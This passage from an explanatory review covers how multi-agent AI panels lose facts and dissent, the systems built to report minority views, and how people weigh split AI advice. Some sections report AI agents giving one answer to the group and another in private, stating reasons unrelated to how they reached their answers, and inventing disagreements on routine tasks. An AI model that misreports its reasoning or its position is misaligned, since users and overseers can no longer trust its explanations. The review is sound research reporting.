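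The argument is right about a general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical. But Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model that is better at judging claims can improve at both. It also helps if the dissenting agent provides evidence. If it attaches the flood report, the others can check the date themselves without deciding how far to trust that agent.

### Sharing facts before choosing sides

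The most effective remedy in these studies was to change the order of the conversation. Li and colleagues had each agent spend two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. On the 18 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored 3.7%, it now scored 80.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 17.3% to 72.7%, and the smaller Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%. Nothing in the instructions indicated that the agents held different facts.

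Assigned dissent, in which an agent objects because that is its role, had less consistent results. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to object raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% on three tasks. The same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Its agents had been sharing their facts well on those tasks, and the objector apparently disrupted this.

Telling agents to be stubborn doesn't help much either. Wan and colleagues found that stubborn agents kept their different positions but lost facts almost as fast as the others. In Ersoz's *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), twelve agents played the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one man gradually persuades eleven others to acquit. With GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, 17 of 18 runs ended without a verdict. The lone dissenter kept raising reasonable doubts, but the others rarely changed their votes. The experiment is small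 and its roles are elaborate, but it shows that a minority can hold its position throughout a discussion without anyone seriously considering its argument.

A simpler precaution is to collect every agent's answer before any of them reads another's. FDA advisers now vote simultaneously for much the same reason. Agents can still change their minds afterwards, but the original split is recorded. This looks more reliable than trying to preserve differences of opinion during the discussion. Fadel and colleagues tried three ways of doing that, including hiding who had said what and having agents write privately before speaking. All three preserved more variety in most runs, but they mostly delayed the loss by about one round.

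In hidden-profile tasks, however, most first answers are wrong. Agents in HiddenBench were right only 8 to 22% of the time before discussion, so a record of their votes could show broad agreement on the wrong option. Developers therefore need to save the facts each agent started with as well as its first answer.

### Models from different developers

Using models from different developers should make shared mistakes less common. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) describes this variety as the most consistently positive explanation reported for the gains from debate. But the results depend heavily on which models are combined.

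Wan and colleagues found that groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts in news stories after three rounds, while groups combining different GPT versions kept 35.7%. Most of this advantage may have come from including two models that retain facts well, rather than from variety. In fully connected discussions among copies of a single model, Gemini 3 kept 64.8%, Qwen 3.5 kept 71.5% and GPT-4.1 kept 32.2%, so the mixed group was only slightly above the average for its three models.

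Tests with small models show a similar pattern. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that mixed teams usually scored between the worst and best teams made of one model. A mixed team can still be useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), pairing Qwen and Llama models cut accuracy on hard arithmetic problems to 33.7%, from 58.8% for Qwen alone. Pairing Llama with Ministral raised accuracy to 62.0%, from at most 39.3% for either model's own team.

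Using different models also doesn't guarantee varied outputs. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting among five models from different families on creative tasks. Debate improved quality but made outputs from separate sessions more alike.

The best evidence for mixing models comes from questions without a correct answer. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) simulated 120 policy deliberations on child welfare and housing. Three agents argued for different options, and then seven evaluators ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator was told to favour a value such as security or simplicity. When all seven ran on the same model, their first choices often clustered on one option. Using seven different models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, reduced Sela's measure of clustering from 70.9% to 46.1% on child welfare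 and from 46.0% to 22.9% on housing.

Less clustering isn't necessarily better, because some of the added disagreement came from a model failing to follow its instructions. Three of the evaluators were assigned the same value, security, but behaved quite differently, partly because one of them often drifted into arguing about performance. Sela estimates that only about half of the expected conflicts between values had faithful reasoning on both sides.

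Sela tried to correct for this by giving more weight to evaluators whose reasons better fitted their assigned values, as rated by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. This reduced clustering further on child welfare, to 40.8%, but raised it slightly on housing, to 26.6%, because the best-rated evaluators on housing happened to prefer the same option. A filter for quality can therefore remove a minority position along with the bad arguments, which is a risk for any system that selects which dissents to report.

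Three earlier designs had failed. In one, the evaluators read summaries of everyone's critiques and could then reconsider. They switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, typically one that none of them had originally supported.

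## AI systems that write a minority report

When a minority position survives the discussion, the system still has to show it to the user. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), a system in which four AI agents discuss a problem and every session is meant to end with a decision and a minority report.

### How DCI reaches a decision

All four agents run on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differ only in their instructions. The Framer works out what the question really is, the Explorer proposes unusual options, the Challenger looks for weak assumptions and risks, and the Integrator tries to combine the others' ideas. These roles are tendencies, so the Explorer can also criticise and the Challenger can also propose options.

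A session goes like this:

1. Each agent privately submits its view of the problem, its proposals, its concerns and its confidence.
2. The system removes duplicates and groups the proposals into at most five options.
3. The agents argue about each option. Every contribution has to be one of 14 types of move, such as challenging an assumption, citing evidence, connecting two ideas or revising one's own view. The system rejects anything that doesn't fit the format and asks again.
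4. The agents revise, merge or drop options until no more than three remain.
5. Each agent scores the remaining options against a list of criteria.
6. The system stops if one option leads by a set margin, if a majority backs it, or if nobody has an objection serious enough to block it.
7. Otherwise the agents return to step 3. After two rounds, a fixed series of rules picks the winner, starting with the option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons.

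About half the sessions (51%) ended with a forced decision under step 7.

The scoring in step 5 gives more weight to agents that are sure of themselves. For each criterion, an agent adds this amount to an option's total:

score × confidence × strength of evidence × fit with the agent's expertise

Suppose there is one criterion, and evidence and expertise are equal. One agent, with confidence 0.9, gives option A a score of 9 and option B a score of 2. Two other agents, each with confidence 0.4, give A a 2 and B a 9. Option A wins by 9.7 to 9.0, so the "minority report" would contain the view of the two agents who prefer B, who are the majority.

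Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident agents are right more often, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared a majority vote with picking the most confident of five agents. On a mixed set of multiple-choice questions, the majority was right 74% of the time and the most confident agent 66%, averaged over five panels. On legal questions, the most confident agent did better, at 75% to the majority's 55%.

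### What the report contains and who writes it

The user receives a packet with five parts:

- the chosen option, with reasons and evidence;
- objections that the agents raised but did not resolve;
- a minority report, with the dissenting agents' positions, reasons and confidence;
- next actions;
- conditions for reopening the decision.

Stating the conditions for reopening a decision is a good idea, though human institutions mostly don't do it. A dissenting Supreme Court justice may predict that the ruling will do harm, but rarely lists the events that should make the Court reconsider it.

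Prakash illustrates the packet with a software problem. Four engineers have three months to build a system that handles 100,000 events a second, processes each exactly once and keeps a complete audit trail. The Explorer proposed a permanent ledger modelled on a blockchain. The Challenger doubted that a team of four could build one. The Framer pointed out that the system could receive an event twice, provided it ignored the duplicate, and an option based on this idea won after one round. The packet recommends reopening the decision if, for example, traffic grows tenfold or the team shrinks.

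The minority report in this example states that the ledger "remains conceptually superior for auditability but impractical within constraints". This is hardly a dissent, because it concedes the majority's main point and doesn't name any agent that still prefers the ledger. An engineering manager would learn which alternative the panel rejected, but not whether any agent thought the panel was wrong.

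Prakash's pseudocode helps explain why. The program builds the minority report from the losing options and the record of the discussion, without prompting a dissenting agent to write anything. It also starts a new record in each round, so in a two-round session an objection from the first round would reach the report only if an agent repeated it in the second. The working software may differ, but any such system could lose objections, because facts often drop out as agents talk. By contrast, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote its own dissent on Iraq, so its reasons at least reached the classified estimate in its own words.

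### What the evaluation measured

Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks of seven kinds. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the outputs from 1 to 10 without being told which system had produced them. The table compares DCI with a single agent and with four agents that debated without a set structure.

| Type of task | Number | DCI | Single agent | Free debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden profile | 5 | 9.56 | 9.25 | 9.03 |
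| New evidence arrives late | 5 | 9.24 | 9.60 | 8.45 |
| Risk analysis | 5 | 8.48 | 8.85 | 7.83 |
| Competing valid positions | 5 | 8.15 | 8.87 | 8.24 |
| Policy | 10 | 8.55 | 8.82 | 8.03 |
| Software architecture | 10 | 8.13 | 8.73 | 5.78 |
| Routine | 5 | 5.39 | 7.88 | 8.58 |
| All tasks | 45 | 8.24 | 8.84 | 7.75 |

DCI used about 238,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, 62 times as many as the single agent. It beat the single agent only on hidden-profile tasks, which are hard for groups because members tend not to share what only they know. Its lead on those was only 0.31 points, across five tasks. The score can't be compared with accuracy on HiddenBench, because the grading model judged overall quality, not just whether the answer was right.

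The row on competing positions is the most relevant here because Prakash included those tasks to test whether preserving disagreement adds value. On these tasks, DCI scored well below the single agent and slightly below free debate. Chance could account for some of the gap, since there were only five tasks, but the result does not support the idea that a minority report improves the answer.

DCI produced a minority report in 98% of sessions, which must mean 44 of the 45, while the comparison systems produced none. Prakash describes those systems briefly, saying for example that the single agent received the full problem, advice to reason carefully and a structured format, and doesn't mention asking any of them for a minority report. If DCI alone had a field for one, the comparison shows only that DCI usually filled in that field.

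A fairer test would ask the single agent to answer and then write the strongest case against its answer. The agent might do well, because it already listed an average of 7.3 objections and 10.5 risks per task, compared with 3.8 and 4.3 for DCI. But a long list of objections may be padded with weak ones.

The 98% rate is also a drawback, because a manager who gets a minority report with almost every decision can't use its presence to tell which decisions need a second look. At least four of the five routine tasks must have ended with a minority report, and Prakash found from the session logs that agents invented tensions on questions with clear answers. By comparison, 56% of argued cases in the Supreme Court's most recent term had a dissent, so a dissent there at least separates some cases from others.

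No humans evaluated the outputs. The grading model scored them on completeness, reasoning, risks, trade-offs and how easy they were to act on, so the scores don't measure whether the minority reports described the agents' disagreements accurately. Two more models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, regraded 20 of the outputs and also scored the single agent higher than DCI, so the overall ranking doesn't seem to depend on which model did the grading.

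It is also unclear which parts of DCI help. On 25 tasks, the full system scored 8.24. It scored 8.61 without the four roles, 8.32 without the typed moves, and 8.33 without the rules for reaching a decision, though these differences could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model, and Prakash ran it with its reasoning mode off, so stronger agents might make better use of the structure. In a small trial on five software tasks, a panel of two Gemini agents and two GPT-4o agents scored 8.71.

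Prakash acknowledges most of this and recommends DCI only for important decisions where people need to see how the panel reached its answer. That restriction is sensible, but someone who pays 62 times as much for a record of disagreement needs it to be accurate, and nobody has yet tested whether it is.

### Overturning the majority instead

Some developers would rather use a minority answer than report it. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), groups of three agents split 2 to 1 on 39.1% of questions across six standard tests, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. Always picking the right side would therefore have raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points over following the majority.

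Based on how each debate had gone, a small program decided whether to overrule the majority. It overruled the majority 48 times, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. A language model given the same job lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

This works reasonably well for questions that have one right answer and need no further discussion. But the program recovered only about a sixth of the possible gain, so most of the correct minority answers stayed hidden. Given these figures, always siding with the lone agent in a 2 to 1 split would be a mistake. But if the question is whether a bridge will hold, a one in four chance that the lone agent is right is a good reason to read its argument.

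### Asking agents that never meet

Liu, an independent researcher, keeps the agents apart in a system called Meta Council so that their disagreements aren't lost or hidden in discussion. The system has a library of more than 100 expert roles, such as health economist or constitutional lawyer. Each chosen expert gives a recommendation, a confidence score and a list of risks, and must also name points on which a reasonable expert might disagree. A synthesizer then writes one document with a section called "Dissenting Views", which gives each dissenter's role, weight and confidence.

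However, Meta Council uses "dissent" more loosely than courts do. If all five experts recommend the same thing and each adds a reservation, the system records five agents with dissenting points, although a judge who included reservations in a majority opinion would not be dissenting.

The amount of dissent also depends heavily on the model. When the experts ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, between 4.4 and 5.0 of the five raised dissenting points on average. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only 0.5 to 0.8 did. A long section of dissenting views may therefore mean only that the developer chose a model that often adds caveats. Different job titles don't guarantee different opinions either. With Llama 3.2 3B, the five experts gave the same answer to 19 of 20 questions.

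The synthesizer's confidence score isn't informative either. Every average Liu reports is 0.50, regardless of subject or model, even though the synthesizer answered 75% of the mixed multiple-choice questions correctly and only 50% of the legal ones. Liu, like Prakash, reports no human evaluation.

MEDLEY, a medical system from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, has a better claim to real differences of opinion because it uses more than 30 separate language models. Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane (2026), in *Leveraging imperfection with MEDLEY*, describe how each model reads the same written case and lists possible diagnoses. The system then sorts them by how many models named each one:

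| Label | Share of models that named the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Primary | 30% or more |
| Alternative | 10 to 29% |
| Minority | Under 10% |

With 30 models, a minority diagnosis is one that only one or two suggest. The report lists those models and what is known about their background, so that a doctor can judge whether an unusual suggestion reflects special knowledge. Abtahi and colleagues treat even possible hallucinations as hypotheses for the doctor to check.

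The background notes are the weakest part. Companies publish little about their training data, so the researchers guessed at it from details such as a model's country of origin. Those guesses can mislead. In a test case of familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited inflammatory disease, European models mentioned the disease an average of 2.0 times each, compared with 5.6 times for American models.

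In Karolinska Institutet's interview *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026), Abtahi described a case in which only one model, trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean, flagged a genetic condition. This closely resembles an invented example in the paper, with four models and a patient who may have the same genetic fever. When the full set of models received a case of this disease, 63% named it, so it was not a minority diagnosis. The demonstration used 12 made-up cases and did not measure accuracy, and there is no evidence yet that MEDLEY has helped a patient.

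By default, the doctor sees only the consensus diagnosis and a sign of how uncertain it is, and has to open the rest. This default makes sense because one kidney case produced 58 alternative diagnoses, some of them implausible. The system can also show a shorter report when most models agree.

That last rule is risky. In a case labelled Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder that causes copper to build up in the body, 90% of the models agreed on post-traumatic stress disorder. In one labelled sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, 95% agreed on heart failure. If the labels give the patients' underlying illnesses, the default screen would have shown a wrong or incomplete diagnosis with high agreement and hidden the right one. The models may agree because they make the same mistake, as the American agencies did when they all believed Iraq had chemical weapons, and a display that reacts to disagreement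 doesn't protect against shared mistakes.

### Minority critiques in a joint statement

Google DeepMind built an earlier system, the Habermas Machine, to help people find a political statement they can all support. It let people in the minority change the joint statement but didn't give them a statement of their own. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

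Small groups, usually of five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The group ranked the leading drafts, wrote critiques of the winner and then chose among revised versions. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a trained human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

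A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. The statements revised in response to the critiques gave the minority more than its proportional weight. Outvoted judges at the Court of Justice of the European Union have a similar influence on the common text. In both cases, the reader of the final text can't tell which parts the minority contributed or what it still objects to.

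This may be a reasonable tradeoff for people who need a statement they can act on together. Critics question whether deliberation should aim at consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that even Habermas did not think it should. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a different prompt could make the machine highlight areas of disagreement instead.

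Developers have generally not built AI systems that write minority reports. In *Habermolt* (2026), AI agents deliberate on behalf of people, and any agent can add a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing. The agents then rank the candidates, but the output is still a single consensus statement.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

DCI's Challenger objects because it is instructed to. *EJAI* (Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for local disputes over data centres that relies even more on assigned dissent. The system is built for residents preparing for a public meeting. Two agents, both running on GPT-4o mini, receive the same evidence. The Environmental Advocate opposes new building while harms remain unresolved, and the Corporate Executive argues that companies can manage them. After the agents answer each other, the system produces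 a table of the shared evidence, the two interpretations and the missing information. It makes no recommendation, so neither agent is in the minority and the resident has to decide.

The roles affected how the agents used the evidence. In a test with 27 sub-questions, the Environmental Advocate answered all of them and the Corporate Executive only 23, because it left out some evidence that conflicted with its priorities. The Corporate Executive also made 14 of the 20 unsupported claims in the tests of the two roles, including one that data centres cool their equipment with recycled water. When the agents responded to each other, they covered 26 or 27 sub-questions, depending on which went first. Two one-sided advocates can therefore give a fairly complete picture together, but a reader who sees only one may be badly misled.

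Some of the 15 people who tried EJAI noticed the problem. One thought the agents had "their conclusions before their information", and another called them stock characters. A third participant took agreement between the two agents as a sign that a claim was credible, but agreement is weak evidence when both use the same model and documents.

Psychologists have long had doubts about assigning people to dissent. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups with a genuine dissenter to groups with an assigned devil's advocate. Genuine dissent led people to produce more and better solutions. A devil's advocate could even backfire by prompting people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

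Some of the reasons don't apply to AI. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) mention that a person who plays devil's advocate may be shunned for challenging powerful colleagues, a risk an AI agent doesn't face. But they point out that someone playing this role often has no real objection and can't speak for members who do. DCI's Challenger has the same limitation.

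Lee and colleagues tested two ways for an AI system to support dissent in 24 groups, each with three people in senior roles and one junior member who held the minority view. In some discussions, the system posted its own counterarguments. In others, the junior member could also send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made people more satisfied. The private channel led junior members to contribute more but left them feeling less safe and less satisfied.

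A language model has no comparable feelings to protect, but the private channel also kept the senior members from knowing whether an objection came from a colleague who disagreed or from software that produced objections on schedule. A minority report creates the same uncertainty for its reader if it mixes a Challenger's routine criticism with another agent's considered conclusion.

Dissent on an AI panel could count as authentic if a model reached a different answer before anyone assigned it a side. DCI collects private proposals only after assigning roles, so it can't show whether a model already disagreed. A developer could first ask each model the question without a role. The developer could also swap the roles and see whether the objection stays with the model or moves with the role. If it moves, it may still be a good objection, and the user can check it against the evidence, but it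 shouldn't count as a vote.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Even when a model's dissent is authentic, the reasons it gives may have had little to do with its answer. A reader can still judge the dissent as an argument by its evidence and logic, just as lawyers can assess Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* without knowing what went on in his mind. But a decision-maker who reads two models' reasons to find out whether they reached the same answer independently needs those reasons to be true accounts of what produced the answers.

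Abtahi and colleagues warn that language models can write polished medical explanations that bear little relation to how they arrived at a diagnosis. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. MEDLEY therefore compares many models' diagnoses instead of trusting any one model's explanation, though errors shared by the models remain a problem.

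*Silent Dissent* (2026) provides more direct evidence by looking at activity inside the models. Several models answered questions and then saw scripted colleagues repeat a different answer. Some models gave in. As these models stated the majority's answer, the researchers could still detect a representation of the fact behind their original answer, even though the models' public statements left it out.

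The trace of the original fact was not just left over from the earlier conversation, because it largely disappeared when a coordinator ordered every agent to state the other answer. On the researchers' measure, it fell from 0.73 to 0.25 in Qwen 3.5 4B, and to 0.04 or less in the three other models. An agent that gives in to its colleagues is evidently doing something different from one that follows an order.

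The experiment does not show that the agents still believed their first answer, and a model could have worked out the original fact again from the question. The scripted colleagues also made the test simpler than a real discussion. Still, the result fits Mansuri and colleagues' finding that agents often give one answer to the group and another in private. If an agent switches sides and then explains why the majority is right, its explanation may be incomplete.

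Developers can test some explanations without looking inside the model. Suppose one of the models assessing the bridge answers no and gives the flood report as its reason. The developer can remove the report from the file and ask again several times. If the model now answers yes, the report probably mattered. If it keeps answering no and gives a different reason each time, the engineer should still check the flood damage, but shouldn't assume that it led the model to object.

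## How people use a split among AI advisers

Even when a system preserves a dissent and reports its reasons accurately, it may not improve anyone's decision, because the reader still has to judge how much the disagreement matters. In the experiments so far, people readily followed unanimous AI advisers, even wrong ones, and gained little from advisers who were almost evenly split. Some of the responses that look confused may be reasonable. Knowing how much a given vote should change a careful reader's mind helps identify which ones are.

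### What a vote count is worth

Suppose each adviser answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p* and wrongly with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, and the advisers are independent. Four answer yes and one answers no. If the right answer is yes, the chance of those particular votes is *p*⁴*q*. If the right answer is no, it is *q*⁴*p*. The first is (*p*/*q*)³ times the second, and the 3 is the majority's lead, four votes minus one. In general, if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability

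1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)*ᵈ*)

For the city engineer's five models, each right 70% of the time, the formula gives 0.986 for a 5 to 0 vote, 0.927 for 4 to 1 and 0.7 for 3 to 2.

Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right once the votes are counted depends only on its lead, not on the size of the panel. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate. Before anyone votes, the majority has a 94% chance of being right. If the vote is 8 to 6, the chance drops to 84.5%, the same as for two advisers who agree. People are therefore right to trust a narrow majority less than the panel's overall record.

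The differences matter most when being probably right isn't enough. If the city engineer wants to be 95% sure before letting heavier trucks onto the bridge, a 5 to 0 vote meets that standard but a 4 to 1 vote doesn't. The starting odds matter too. Suppose nine in ten bridges of this kind are safe, and the models are equally accurate on safe and unsafe bridges but don't take that figure into account. A 3 to 2 vote that the bridge is unsafe then raises the probability of danger from 10% to only about 21%. The majority is probably wrong, but the engineer should still order an inspection.

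One weakness of the formula is that it treats the advisers' accuracy as known. It gives a 51 to 48 vote the same 93% as a 4 to 1 vote, because both have a lead of three. Few people should trust that figure for the closer vote, since 99 independent advisers with 70% accuracy would almost never split so evenly. Such a split suggests that the question is much harder for them than most.

### Good advisers often disagree

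A user who consults more advisers will also see more disagreement, even if all of them are good. Sasahara and colleagues measure this with what they call visible dissent, meaning at least two votes on each side. A 3 to 2 vote counts, but a 4 to 1 vote does not, since a lone dissent may be just one adviser's mistake. For *K* independent advisers, the probability of visible dissent is

1 − *qᴷ⁻¹*(*Kp* + *q*) − *pᴷ⁻¹*(*Kq* + *p*)

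The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one adviser is right, and the second is the chance that at most one is wrong. For five advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the formula gives a 44% chance of a visible split, and the panel is unanimous only about 17% of the time. Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time visibly split on about 61% of questions, although their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. A couple of dissenting votes in a large panel are therefore normal and don't mean anything has gone wrong.

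As a panel grows, visible dissent and a correct majority both become almost certain, but at different rates. For *K* advisers who are each right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the chance of a nearly unanimous vote shrinks roughly in proportion to *pᴷ*, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly in proportion to (2√(*pq*))*ᴷ*. The two rates are equal when *p* = 4*q*, which is an accuracy of 80%. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel is more likely to be visibly split than to have a correct majority. This first happens at six advisers with 60% accuracy and at 14 with 70% accuracy, and it never happens at 80% or above.

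Sasahara and colleagues present this boundary mainly as a guide to which panel sizes are worth testing on people, and that seems the right use for it. Crossing it makes no sudden difference to a user whose advisers improve from 79% to 81%. A split and a correct majority can also occur together, as they do 89% of the time in the panel of 14.

They also warn against using an average accuracy from a benchmark. Suppose the 14 advisers are right 51% of the time on half of the questions and 89% of the time on the other half. Their average is still 70%, but the majority is right on only 76% of questions instead of 94%, because it does little better than a coin toss on the hard half. A user who knows only the average can't tell which half a question belongs to, though a close vote strongly suggests the hard half.

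The formula also helps check whether a panel's models are independent. If five models, each 70% accurate, all agree on far more than 17% of questions, the questions may vary in difficulty, or the models may be making the same mistakes.

### When unanimity is weaker than a split

Shared mistakes can make a unanimous vote less reliable than one with a dissenter. Suppose that on three questions in ten, five models all follow the same line of reasoning and give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other seven, the models answer independently, and each is right 70% of the time. A 5 to 0 vote is right only 78% of the time, while a 4 to 1 vote is right 93% of the time, because it can occur only on questions where the models reasoned separately. Real errors overlap less neatly, so a majority with one dissenter rarely has this much advantage over a unanimous vote. But the example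 shows why an engineer who sees five identical answers should ask how the models reached them.

Sasahara and colleagues simulated 14 advisers that were each 70% accurate and had a fairly strong tendency to err together. All 14 were wrong on about one question in 66. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about one question in 20 million. A user would be unable to tell unanimous agreement on a wrong answer from unanimous agreement on the right one.

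Actual models overlap a great deal. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on nine AI judges that labelled 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, where independence predicts fewer than one. The study converts this overlap into a number of independent votes, using the average correlation *r* between two judges' errors:

effective votes = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges would be equivalent to 1.95, and adding more judges at the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6.

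*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors probably don't explain the whole gap, because a vote that counts weaker models equally can do worse than the best model even if the models err independently. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions.

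Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research and because a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, the gap is large, and the models came from three different companies.

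Choosing models from different developers may help less than users expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims. In one test, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in a second version of the test it rose slightly. This share also depends on how often each model errs,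 so a less accurate partner can cancel out the benefit of more independent errors. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false.

The same study includes a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The developer asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. But the test can't detect a pair of models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and those models would look the most trustworthy to a user.

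Agreement among copies of one model can be misleading. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority was wrong 48% of the time. If a model is more likely to be wrong than right about a particular question, asking it again makes a wrong majority more likely, even though it draws each answer independently. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and the error rate also depends on how developers use a model. A smaller version that reasoned step by step was wrong in 28% of the cases where its answers mostly agreed.

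### One, three or five advisers

Researchers who study how people use AI advice call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgment when it is wrong. The survey experiments on divided court rulings measured whether people accepted someone else's decision. In studies of AI advice, participants make the decision themselves, so researchers can check whether seeing a split among advisers makes them more accurate.

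For *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether a person in old US census data earned more than $50,000, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again. Participants first gave their own answer, then read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each with a short explanation, and answered again. The advisers were simple prediction models called decision trees, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Each adviser was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

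Having three advisers helped people more than having one on two of the three tasks, by 3 to 4 percentage points. Having five was not significantly better than having one on any of the tasks.

The next table shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer after starting with the opposite one. The second column gives the majority's chance of being right if the advisers had been independent. They were not, because they had all learned from the same 500 cases.

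| Vote | Chance the majority is right, if independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 98.6% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 3 to 0 | 92.7% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4 to 1 | 92.7% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

People responded to the votes in roughly the right order, but they also seem to have reacted to unanimity itself. Votes of 3 to 0 and 4 to 1 have the same lead and so should be equally persuasive, yet participants switched 10 to 21 percentage points less often when the vote was 4 to 1. This comparison is only suggestive, because different people saw the panels of three and five, and Tsuchiya and Baba did not test it. It fits psychological research, going back to Solomon Asch in the 1950s, showing that a single dissenter makes it much easier to resist a majority.

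Dissent can protect people from bad advice. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 20% of the time when all five advisers were wrong, but 68% of the time when the advisers split 3 to 2 and the majority was wrong. The close split also made people more likely to reject good advice. Participants who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 99% of the time when all five advisers recommended it, but only 31% of the time when three of the five did.

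When one of the five advisers dissented, participants' final answers were significantly more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks. When the advisers split 3 to 2, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task. Participants' confidence rose after unanimous advice, barely changed after a 4 to 1 vote, and fell significantly after a 3 to 2 vote in two of the tasks.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a nearly even split confused people, and some participants did complain of confusion when the advisers disagreed. But the difficulty of the cases could also explain the results. The researchers randomized the panel's size but not the split, which depended on the case. Five similar models are most likely to disagree about an ambiguous person, whose income or behaviour is also hard for a participant to predict. The majority's advice in those cases was probably less accurate than usual,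 so participants had less to gain from it.

A rough calculation supports this, treating the participant's first answer as one more independent vote with 64% accuracy. A majority that disagrees with the participant is right about 88% of the time if it is 4 to 1, but only 57% of the time if it is 3 to 2. A perfectly rational participant would switch in both cases, but reluctance to follow a 3 to 2 vote lowers accuracy very little, and may not lower it at all if the advisers make some of the same mistakes. Participants probably lost more accuracy by being reluctant to follow 4 to 1 votes on reoffending and dating, where fewer than half of those who disagreed with the majority changed their minds.

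Some participants saw a panel of three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational style. These additions did not significantly affect accuracy or how often people followed the advice.

### Disagreement that changed nothing

In another experiment, showing people disagreement had no effect on their decisions. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers ran the model three times for each car: with only the photographs, with only the technical details, and with both. All participants saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the two separate verdicts, which agreed for some cars and conflicted for others.

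The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the advice was correct, but participants treated it as if it did.

| | Separate verdicts agreed | Separate verdicts conflicted |
|---|---|---|
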